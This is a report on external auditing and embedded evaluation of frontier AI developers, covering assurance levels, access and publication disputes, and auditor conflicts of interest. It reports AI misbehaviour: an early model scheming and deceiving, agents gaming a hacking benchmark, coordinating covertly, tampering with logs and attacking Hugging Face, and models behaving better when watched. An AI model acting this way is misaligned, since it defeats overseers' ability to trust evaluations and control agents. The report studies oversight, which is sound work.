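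In 2025, Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4, even for use within the company. Apollo had found that the model schemed and deceived at high rates when deception helped it achieve its goals. Anthropic published this advice in the system card and released a later version in which it believed the problem was less severe. But Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in its own tests, so it might have made the same changes without Apollo.

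The US government has had a more obvious effect on releases. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* attributes the request to the model's advanced capabilities. Officials and OpenAI considered it comparable to Anthropic's Mythos, whose hacking ability had caused alarm in Washington. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases (quoted in Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026).

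METR published its report on GPT-5.6 Sol at almost the same time and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals at software and research tasks. This doesn't contradict the government's concern, since a model can be dangerous without being far ahead. But OpenAI's reason to restrict the release came from the White House, not from METR's finding.

An outside finding can also come close to a company's threshold without affecting the release. In its assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had looked for a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Shortly before Anthropic published the Mythos 5.2 system card, METR estimated from its more detailed examination of the company that AI was making Anthropic's research about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times. The estimate was too uncertain to rule out a figure of 2 or more. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the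 threshold and released it, but Mowshowitz argues that the company should have treated the threshold as crossed.

A developer's own staff are better placed than an invited evaluator to get a release delayed. They can test a model throughout its development, and they work for the people who decide whether to release it. An outside evaluator such as METR can spend ten days with a model and write an alarming report, but it has no power to stop the launch.

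## Audits of the whole company and evaluators placed inside it

An evaluator with unlimited time to test a model would still miss much of what makes its developer safe or dangerous. The model mainly responsible for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to the company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. An evaluator who tested only models OpenAI was about to release would not have seen it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development.

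### What a test of one model misses

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a check that is accurate about what it covers but misleading about the company as a whole. For example, an auditor might correctly find that a developer's best-known product is well controlled, but the developer also has unfinished models, versions made for particular customers, and internal tools that may have wider permissions than anything it sells.

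A model can also become more dangerous without itself changing, if the company connects it to a new tool or loosens a filter. Parts that are each safe alone can be unsafe in combination. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a short chat may still do damage when it works for hours with access to other software.

Evaluators can also miss weak security. A company may protect its public service well but neglect the computers that store its model weights. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without any of the safeguards that evaluators had tested. At least two frontier developers have had AI research secrets stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues.

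A model test also cannot show whether the safety team has enough staff or whether managers followed their own release procedure. To judge that, an auditor has to know who made each decision, who wrote the supporting documents, and what incentives those people had.

### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed "frontier AI auditing", in which independent experts would use confidential evidence to examine the whole company. The auditors would verify the company's specific claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

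The proposal covers deliberate misuse of AI, unintended AI behavior, models and data being stolen or tampered with, and harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. It leaves out broader social changes, such as people losing skills by relying on AI, because these are hard to trace to one company's actions.

Auditors would need evidence about the company's models and the software around them, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. Hardware records can reveal activity the company hasn't mentioned. If the records account for only 70 percent of the company's chips last month, the auditor can ask what the other 30 percent were doing. Evidence about decisions includes incident reports, meeting minutes and interviews with staff. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

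The final report would state what the auditor examined and left out, what it concluded and why, and how much confidence the evidence supports. If the public got only a summary, the auditor would confirm that it was fair. The auditor would list the conditions each conclusion depends on, such as a particular model version, and the conclusion would lapse if they changed.

### Four levels of assurance

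Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to distinguish quick checks from thorough ones. The costs below are rough estimates, and the dates are forecasts from January 2026. The forecasts for the top two levels assumed that heavy investment would begin soon.

| Level | Time | Main access | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API, its reasoning, some internal documents, a few key staff | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
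| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Some of the model's internals, samples of training and test records, incident and decision records, staff from several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | All models' internals, any system, decision or relevant employee, continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

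At AAL-1, the auditor relies mostly on what the company says. The auditor can reach modest conclusions, for example that three weeks of testing found no sign that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor can also catch glaring discrepancies between a company's policies and its other documents, but would miss a model that the company didn't mention or a written procedure that the company doesn't follow.

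An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on first-hand evidence. The auditor reruns a sample of the company's tests and checks that the model being examined is the one customers use. This can establish that staff followed the release procedure for a particular model, and it can expose carelessness or selective reporting of favourable test results. A company determined to deceive could still hide a training run in an area the auditor didn't sample.

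At AAL-3, auditors can examine anything and watch major decisions as the company makes them. They could support a claim that the company had done no secret training runs above an agreed size. They would catch most concealment, but could miss an elaborate fraud in which the company had tampered with the monitoring equipment.

AAL-4 is for readers who assume the company will cheat if it can. Several teams work independently, inspect buildings at short notice and test chips for tampering. Brundage and colleagues think such audits might one day verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China. The audits could still miss a completely new method of evasion, or an attack that exploits an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography.

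They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the end of 2025 the best existing work had only just reached AAL-1, and most outside testing was well below it. Their example of the best work was METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

### Are the weights secure?

Suppose a developer claims that its model weights are secure. That claim is too vague to audit, so the auditor asks for a more specific one. The developer replies that only 40 named employees can copy the weights of its best model, and that its security team would notice an unauthorised attempt within an hour.

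In an AAL-1 audit, API access doesn't help the auditor check this, because a model's answers don't show who can copy it. The auditor reads the security policy, interviews the head of security and gets a written statement that the list of 40 is complete. The auditor might notice that the policy doesn't mention backup copies. But if 200 people had access, the auditor probably wouldn't find out, and could conclude only that the documents had no obvious gap.

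In an AAL-2 audit, the auditor compares the list with a sample of access records and asks engineers how they reach the weights in practice. Security specialists might also try to copy the weights. These checks could well reveal the other 160 people. If they didn't, the auditor could say that, in the systems examined, the controls worked as described. The audit might still miss a forgotten copy in a customer's data centre.

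An AAL-3 auditor can examine every storage system and monitor access for years. The auditor could then account for all known copies of a model's weights and repeatedly test whether the security team notices staged thefts within an hour. An insider who had corrupted the monitoring could still steal the weights undetected. Brundage and colleagues give the example of someone carrying weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, which is simple to do and hard to detect.

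At AAL-4, several teams check records that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. They inspect data centres without warning and offer rewards to employees who report a theft. Their conclusion could hold even if the company's managers were lying. But they would still struggle to rule out a theft that happened before the reliable records began.

### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Embedded evaluation is a way to get some of this deeper access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both the finished models and how the company trained them. Amodei presented this as the first step in slowing AI development, since rivals would need a way to verify that everyone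 had slowed down. He committed Anthropic to the step immediately, whatever other companies did.

Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models. But Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, points to Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An evaluator inside the company can look for what the company left out of those pages.

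OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge the same day. Six days later the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR and Brundage's institute AVERI, published an open letter with its conditions. Dozens of people signed it, among them the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. As The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports, the letter demanded that evaluators have:

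- the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's own assessors
- direct access to the board
- freedom to publish their results
- protection from retaliation

It also asked each company to bring in several evaluators with different specialities and points of view. The coalition has an interest in these terms because some of its members do this work, but the terms would make it harder for a company to steer an evaluator towards a favourable answer.

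### What has started

Anthropic acted first, announcing a partnership on the day of the letter with the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. On 15 October, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. METR sent six people, who got company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks.

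OpenAI announced its pilot programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as participants. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them, or on their successors. The team will look at training, tests and internal use, and at whether anyone monitoring a model's reasoning would notice such an attempt.

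Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, got much less access. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, beginning in early December, to review some of the company's tests for problems such as deception. Transluce's staff can use a few models, read their unedited reasoning and examine transcripts from earlier training and tests. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-level access. In length and depth, the project is closer to AAL-1 than AAL-2.

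Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction, because such a model was behind the Hugging Face attack. But a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete findings, and Transluce can reveal which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), AI safety researchers say the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge, but praises the choice of evaluators and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to let them in. Both judgements seem fair. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details.

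### Six days at OpenAI

Outsiders had already worked briefly inside OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. Soon after the attack became public, METR urged companies to keep systematic records of AI misbehaviour and allow independent investigations of the worst cases, The Decoder reported. OpenAI then let in two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), was based on a total of six days at the company's premises.

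The investigators found that the attack was part of a much larger effort to cheat. OpenAI's agents had been working on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, and within four hours they had a trick that worked on the whole benchmark. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, says about 1,200 agents in separate test environments then used an unauthorised message board. The agents spent days working out how to make the scoring system accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

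Six days was enough to produce a detailed public account of this behaviour. But OpenAI limited the investigation to 7 to 13 July, and Fortune (2026) reported that the activity leading up to the attack began in May. The team's task was to understand how the agents behaved, while OpenAI itself investigated why its safeguards had failed, with the security company CrowdStrike helping to validate key findings. Redwood Research notes that the team did not see OpenAI's report before publication and that checking its claims was outside the investigation's scope. The outsiders therefore examined the models much more closely than they examined the company, although the company's failure to stop the models was at least as important.

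OpenAI says it has since tightened its monitoring of agents' reasoning, the tools they use and the actions they take. These changes fit the findings well, but OpenAI would probably have made many of them without the outside assessment, because it was also responding to its own investigation and a very embarrassing incident. It says the assessment informed its analysis but doesn't specify which changes resulted.

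### A second opinion on Anthropic's risks

Anthropic publishes risk reports assessing how dangerous its models are, and it has had METR review several of them. The company gave METR a private version of its August report and extensive other confidential data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

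This result is more useful than simple approval. A reviewer who saw only the public report would have found it harder to accept the main conclusion while challenging the threshold. However, METR published its review on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it was assessing, and an early warning loses much of its value if the review takes that long.

The same day, METR published its wider assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. METR could still state its main conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so even experts who saw everything might disagree. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they cannot see.

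This work involved much more access to confidential data than a normal AAL-1 audit does. But METR published it only three weeks after Anthropic announced the new access, whereas an AAL-2 audit should take months.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 later in November despite METR's doubts, which may have contributed to the training delay that Amodei announced at the end of the month.

### Can it work in practice?

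Cost is the easiest objection to answer, at least for the largest companies. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each say they expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Even a high-level audit at several million dollars a year is small by comparison. Smaller developers would find audits harder to afford, and audits also take up staff time. Brundage and colleagues reply that the level of audit should depend on the risk, and that automation may make audits cheaper.

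Protecting secrets is harder, because every auditor with deep access is another person who could leak valuable research or whose account a spy could break into. An auditor who works for several developers might carry ideas from one to another, even unintentionally. Brundage and colleagues suggest having auditors work on site with company computers and splitting the most sensitive material among different people. Other industries do this. For instance, when one company considers buying another, a small separate team can examine confidential records without passing them to colleagues who might misuse them.

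Software could also let auditors run tests without seeing everything. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a system in which neither side has to reveal its secrets, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes a simpler method called BenchRisk, which rates the quality of benchmarks. An auditor could use it to rate a company's private tests and publish the results without revealing the questions.

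There may not be enough people to do these audits. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. By that standard, six people from METR can examine only a small part of Anthropic, and METR is also taking part in OpenAI's pilot. Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor to bring in specialists from other organisations, and they want universities to supply more of these specialists. That could work for established fields such as computer security, but people who understand the newest training methods will be harder to find because most of them work for the companies that need auditing.

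The speed at which AI changes also makes auditing harder. Brundage and colleagues would review slow-moving things, such as safety culture, once or twice a year. A new model or serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would continuously monitor the product for changes. This is sensible, but nobody has agreed how large a change should invalidate an earlier conclusion. Auditors would never finish if every small update counted, but they could miss a dangerous change to a safeguard if they considered only new models.

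Deep access to documents can also be useless without people to explain them. Chiodo told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents "has exactly the same effect" as giving them none. Auditors need to ask employees which documents matter and whether daily practice matches them. Brundage and colleagues include interviews at every level, and Anthropic says its embedded evaluators will be able to speak directly to staff. The obvious danger is that employees will say what their managers want. Interviews therefore need protection for people who contradict the official account, as well as records to check their answers against. (Working alongside the staff may also make evaluators too friendly to criticise them.)

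Placing evaluators inside a company also doesn't stop models from behaving differently for different people. Transluce found in August that models tended to answer more cautiously when they believed they were talking to an AI company's employee. The differences were small on average, but an evaluator with a staff account might see slightly better behaviour than the public does. Chiodo recommends sampling what models do when they don't think they are being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that this won't help anyone anticipate new problems.

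A larger weakness is that embedded evaluators lack state authority. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, but those supervisors act for the state. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it, which is correct for now. Amodei wants governments to require other frontier developers to accept embedded evaluators too, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes them one of five principles for new legislation. Until such a law passes, a developer that dislikes its evaluators' conclusions can ask them to leave.

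## Who picks, pays and edits the auditor

A company that can ask its evaluators to leave can replace them with friendlier ones. If the company also pays them, evaluators who report bad news may lose the next contract.

A simple calculation shows how strong the temptation can be. Suppose an auditor finds a serious problem and considers leaving it out of the report. Leaving it out is profitable if

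q × F > p × L

Here q is how much a harsh report would reduce the auditor's chance of getting more work, F is the profit from that work, p is the chance that someone discovers the omission, and L is what the auditor would then lose. If future work would bring $10 million in profit and a harsh report would cut the chance of getting it by 50 percentage points, the auditor gains $5 million on average by keeping quiet. With a 5 percent chance of discovery, honesty is more profitable only if the auditor would lose more than $100 million when caught.

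Few auditors would make this calculation, and many would report the problem whatever the result. But companies that can choose their auditors will tend to choose lenient ones, so strict auditors can lose business even if nobody is corrupt.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution for the state regulator. In 2013 Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, reported a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants. They randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 to hire and pay auditors as before. The new system made four changes:

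- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements.

Duflo and colleagues found that, under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), when 59 percent actually did. The auditors typically reported emissions just below the limit.

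Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems, and they were more truthful at the plants that hadn't chosen or paid them. This is strong evidence that the false reports came from the incentives and not just from a few dishonest firms.

The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system. If pollution followed a bell curve, a cut of that size would move a plant from the middle of the ranking to cleaner than about 58 percent of plants. The worst polluters made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator punished extreme violations most severely. Few studies of audits follow the effect from more honest reports to less pollution.

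The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the plants got them as a package. In the calculation above, random assignment and the central fund reduced q almost to zero, repeat measurements raised p, and incentive pay raised L.

The researchers later promoted their findings to Indian government agencies and the US Environmental Protection Agency, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a brief from 3ie, a nonprofit that funds studies of development programmes.

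### Would it work for AI?

AI developers that choose and pay their evaluators create the same temptation, so the main lesson probably applies to them too. But copying the Gujarat system would be much harder.

Random assignment works well when there are hundreds of plants and many interchangeable auditors. There are only a few frontier AI developers, and the few organisations able to examine them each have their own speciality, so a lottery might assign experts on biological weapons to investigate whether a model deceives its users.

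An engineer can check a pollution auditor's reading by putting a probe in the chimney. But two competent teams can disagree about whether a model is close to automating AI research, and neither can look up the right answer. Paying evaluators to agree with a second team could encourage both to give the conventional answer. Repeat checks would be safer if limited to questions with a clear answer, such as what a model scored on a test or who can copy its weights.

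Finally, Gujarat had a regulator that required the audits and could punish plants for the results. Without one, a more truthful report may not change what the company does.

### Factory inspectors and credit ratings

Research on factory inspections suggests the problem isn't limited to Gujarat. Many global brands have codes of conduct for their suppliers, on matters such as working hours and safety, and send private auditors to check compliance. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied nearly 17,000 of these audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the brand, paid for the audit. They also reported fewer when someone on the team had visited the factory before, or when the team was all male, less experienced or less trained.

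This evidence is weaker than the Gujarat experiment because nobody assigned the auditors at random. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may have better factories, and a factory on its second visit may have fixed the problems found on the first. The researchers adjusted for such differences as far as their data allowed. *Monitoring the Monitors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014) concludes that organisations shouldn't pay for their own audits and that auditors should rotate. It also reports that training specifically in auditing led to more reported violations, while higher academic qualifications made no significant difference. This is relevant to AI, where a brilliant researcher may never have learned how to question a reluctant manager.

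Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis are the best-known failure. Banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's to rate how safe the securities were. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the one that offered the best rating. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Incentives weren't the only cause, because the agencies' models also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall. But an agency that adopted a more cautious model would have lost business to its rivals.

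### Anthropic pays its own evaluator

Anthropic chose Faculty, an Accenture business, as its first embedded evaluator in September 2026 and will fund the work directly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic said in the announcement that the money should ideally come from a pooled fund or a government. Anthropic was paying because neither kind of funding existed yet.

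Anthropic deserves credit for admitting this, but it had other options. For example, it could have put the money into a trust and let independent trustees choose the evaluator. It had already worked with METR, which doesn't charge.

Payment isn't the only conflict of interest. Accenture has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, of any Anthropic customer, and it makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. A report that Claude was dangerous could embarrass Accenture in front of its clients, so it has a reason to hope that Claude passes the tests. Anthropic presents Accenture's experience of how businesses use AI as an advantage, and it may well help Faculty design realistic tests.

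Under the criteria for independence that Anthropic set out in October, evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture can easily argue that it doesn't depend on Anthropic financially. Even if Anthropic paid Accenture the entire $1 billion it expects to invest in evaluation over five years, that $200 million a year would be well under 1 percent of Accenture's revenue. The same money would matter far more to Faculty alone. Operational dependence is a harder question, because Accenture's staff use Claude Code heavily.

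### The fight over publication

An auditor with no financial conflict is little use to the public if the company can edit the report. In September Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI promised evaluators "editorial independence". But on 13 October Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the negotiations, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

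The companies worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. The parties discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. But an employee may be less willing to talk about a safety problem while a colleague is watching, and an evaluator who can work for only one developer has more to lose by offending it.

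*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, according to the two sources, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

Anthropic replied that the account didn't fit all its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, reached their own findings and decided what to publish. With new firms, it kept the right to review and approve reports while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

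Anthropic's exception for new firms is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. A new firm may well make mistakes, but Anthropic could correct them by commenting on a draft, without the power to block the report. OpenAI's position is better on this point, although much depends on who decides whether a cut is "large".

More generous terms seem possible. Reuters saw a contract stating that the developers already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent.

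Companies have legitimate secrets, but a Reuters source with knowledge of past dealings with the companies said that valuable secrets can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. Anthropic gives computing power and training methods as examples of commercially sensitive information. An evaluator may need those facts to explain how quickly a company's models are becoming more dangerous.

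Amodei's proposal lets Anthropic redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but not merely unfavourable findings. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one." She has a point, because a company could honestly classify an unfavourable fact as proprietary and be relieved to remove it.

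### METR's money and friends

METR has gone further than most evaluators to avoid financial pressure. It relies on donations, but refuses them from employees of frontier developers, and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR says it accepts no compensation for its evaluations and risk assessments.

This is expensive. In a post for METR, its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explained that the group has to compete with AI developers on pay because it needs staff who understand the latest safety research and might otherwise work for them. In August METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which shows that donors can support such work on a substantial scale. But donors can lose interest, and they have their own opinions about AI.

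Apollo Research, which is also taking part in OpenAI's pilot, takes the opposite approach. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says Apollo generally charges a fair market price because evaluators should be paid for their work. It also says Apollo refuses any payment that depends on the result and takes staff off an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company. These rules are sensible but don't remove the main temptation, the hope of another contract.

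METR also faces that pressure because it needs access. Developers give it a significant amount of free model use. Of the 15 model evaluations METR lists, it did only three without company involvement, all on Chinese models that anyone could download.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is unusually frank about the companies' influence on it. For this pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR confidential information about their most capable internal models. None could veto the public report, an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But each could withdraw without the public finding out, and could redact information about itself. METR mentioned the redactions only if it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions.

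METR says its need for good relationships with the companies influenced these terms and some of its judgements. It was reluctant to challenge redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that were not particularly relevant to its main assessment.

An evaluator should leave out claims it can't defend. But if it applies a stricter standard to unflattering claims than to flattering ones, the report will be biased even if every sentence is true. METR still reached the unwelcome conclusion that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started small operations without human knowledge or permission, though it thought the agents couldn't have made these operations very hard to shut down.

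METR's critics are more concerned about personal ties. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing safety groups too close to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left for METR.

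METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. That is a good answer about the investigation, but the connection still matters because METR is now part of OpenAI's pilot. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose any that remain. The obvious step would be to keep that investigator off work involving OpenAI.

Critics also object to links between evaluators and effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and has long warned about AI catastrophe. Friends in the movement might lead an evaluator to exaggerate a danger that friends at OpenAI might lead the same person to play down. These biases can't be relied on to cancel out, but an organisation could include people with different views in the team or ask a sceptic to review the draft.

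Banning auditors from hiring people from AI companies would be a mistake, since few others know how frontier developers work. A waiting period before recruits examine their former employer would preserve more of that expertise.

### Friday drinks

Evaluators who start with no ties to a company may form some while working in its offices. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, told Krywko that auditors go for drinks with the staff on Friday nights until "the staffers become almost your friends". Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", meaning that the evaluators gradually adopt the company's point of view.

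The factory research partly supports this worry, since teams reported fewer violations at places they had visited before. But a factory auditor can learn a checklist quickly, whereas an evaluator may need months to understand how a developer trains and monitors its models. Sending in new evaluators every few weeks would prevent friendships, but it would also leave them too little time to find much. It would be better to have people inside the company gather the evidence and colleagues who have never worked there review their conclusions.

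### What each remedy can fix

Reformers have proposed or tried several ways to protect auditors from these pressures. The table shows what each would remove and what would remain.

| Remedy | Pressure it removes | Pressure that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | The company can't stop paying a strict auditor | It may still choose the auditor |
| Assignment by a regulator | The company can't choose a lenient auditor | It may still withhold evidence, and the regulator may have its own agenda |
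| Rotation | The auditor has no long relationship to protect | The company may choose a lenient successor |
| Ban on consulting | The auditor has no other contracts with the company to lose | The auditor may still want to keep the audit |
| Guaranteed publication with marked redactions | The company can't bury or quietly edit the report | The auditor may soften it before anyone edits it |
| Liability | The auditor can't treat a dishonest report as free of risk | The penalty deters only if someone can discover the dishonesty |

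Pooled funding and assigning evaluators to developers work best together. If developers all paid into a fund but still chose their own evaluators, lenient evaluators would keep getting the work. The September accord between the companies and President Trump leaves the companies to hire their own auditors. Even Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect in 2028, will require large developers to commission their own independent audits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Those developers may still be able to avoid a particular auditor.

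Assigning auditors is also politically difficult. After the financial crisis, the US Senate voted for a board that would assign credit-rating agencies to certain new securities. The final law ordered only a study of the idea, and issuers continued to choose their agencies. A government could also use assignment to punish an AI company it disliked or protect one it favoured. A board independent of both the companies and the White House would be safer. Since there are so few evaluators, the board could match them to companies by expertise instead of drawing lots.

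The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and another $27 million from other work for it. After Enron's fraud came to light, Congress banned auditors of listed companies from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and required the partner in charge to rotate every five years. Accenture's conflict is different, because it is mainly Anthropic's customer and a seller of AI services to others. A rule for AI would therefore need to cover any large commercial relationship with the developer, not just consulting. That would exclude many big technology consultancies and worsen the shortage of evaluators.

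Guaranteed publication is cheaper and could start immediately. A contract could give the company a fixed time to request cuts, require the report to mark and explain every cut, and let an independent person settle disputes. It should also let the evaluator announce that a company has withdrawn. METR's pilot had no such rule, so a company that disliked how the assessment was going could have left without embarrassment.

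Liability is harder to get right. An auditor's losses can be very large, but they may come long after the damage. Standard & Poor's paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle claims by the US government and several states over its ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, and the danger of losing the whole firm hadn't prevented its failures. The threat of huge damages could also drive out nonprofits like METR and leave the work to companies the size of Accenture, which can afford lawyers and insurance but often have more business with AI developers to protect. A law could reduce that risk by penalising auditors who lie or are grossly careless, while protecting those who make an honest mistake about a new technology.

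## Certificates for AI management and AI agents

Even an honest auditor's certificate can mislead people who think it covers more than it does. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that when major risks fall outside an assessment's scope, customers may mistake a limited finding for approval of the whole system. Avani Desai runs Schellman, an American firm that issues AI certificates, so her warning is well informed but also promotes careful certifiers.

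ISO/IEC 42001 is the main international certificate for how a company manages AI. A newer one, AIUC-1, covers AI agents, which are programs that use tools and carry out tasks with little supervision.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023) is a standard for management systems. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities, records and regular reviews that a company uses to control part of its work. Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, from a frontier developer to a hotel chain, can apply for a certificate.

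Sajewski (2024), in *What Are the ISO 42001 Requirements?*, lists the subjects of the standard's seven main clauses as context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. In practice, a company has to:

- decide which activities and AI systems its management system covers
- adopt an AI policy and name the people responsible for it
- assess the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people and society
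- choose controls for those risks, train its staff and keep records
- audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct what went wrong

An annex lists 38 controls, on subjects such as data quality and how staff can report concerns. The company writes a "statement of applicability" that records which controls it uses and why it left out the others.

The standard requires a method for judging risk, but the company decides how much risk to accept. Suppose two companies each find that their model gives useful advice on growing a dangerous virus in 1 of 100 attempts. This is unacceptable under one company's policy and tolerable under the other's. Both could get a certificate if they followed their own policies and could justify them.

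### How a company gets certified

India's national accreditation board, NABCB, lists the rules for certifiers clause by clause in a checklist, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). In the first stage of an audit, the certifier reads the company's documents to understand the system and judge whether the company is ready. In the second, normally on the company's premises, auditors interview staff, watch them work and examine records to see whether the company follows its own policies. The two sides agree the dates in advance, and the company can object to a particular auditor. A guide, who may be an employee, usually accompanies each auditor.

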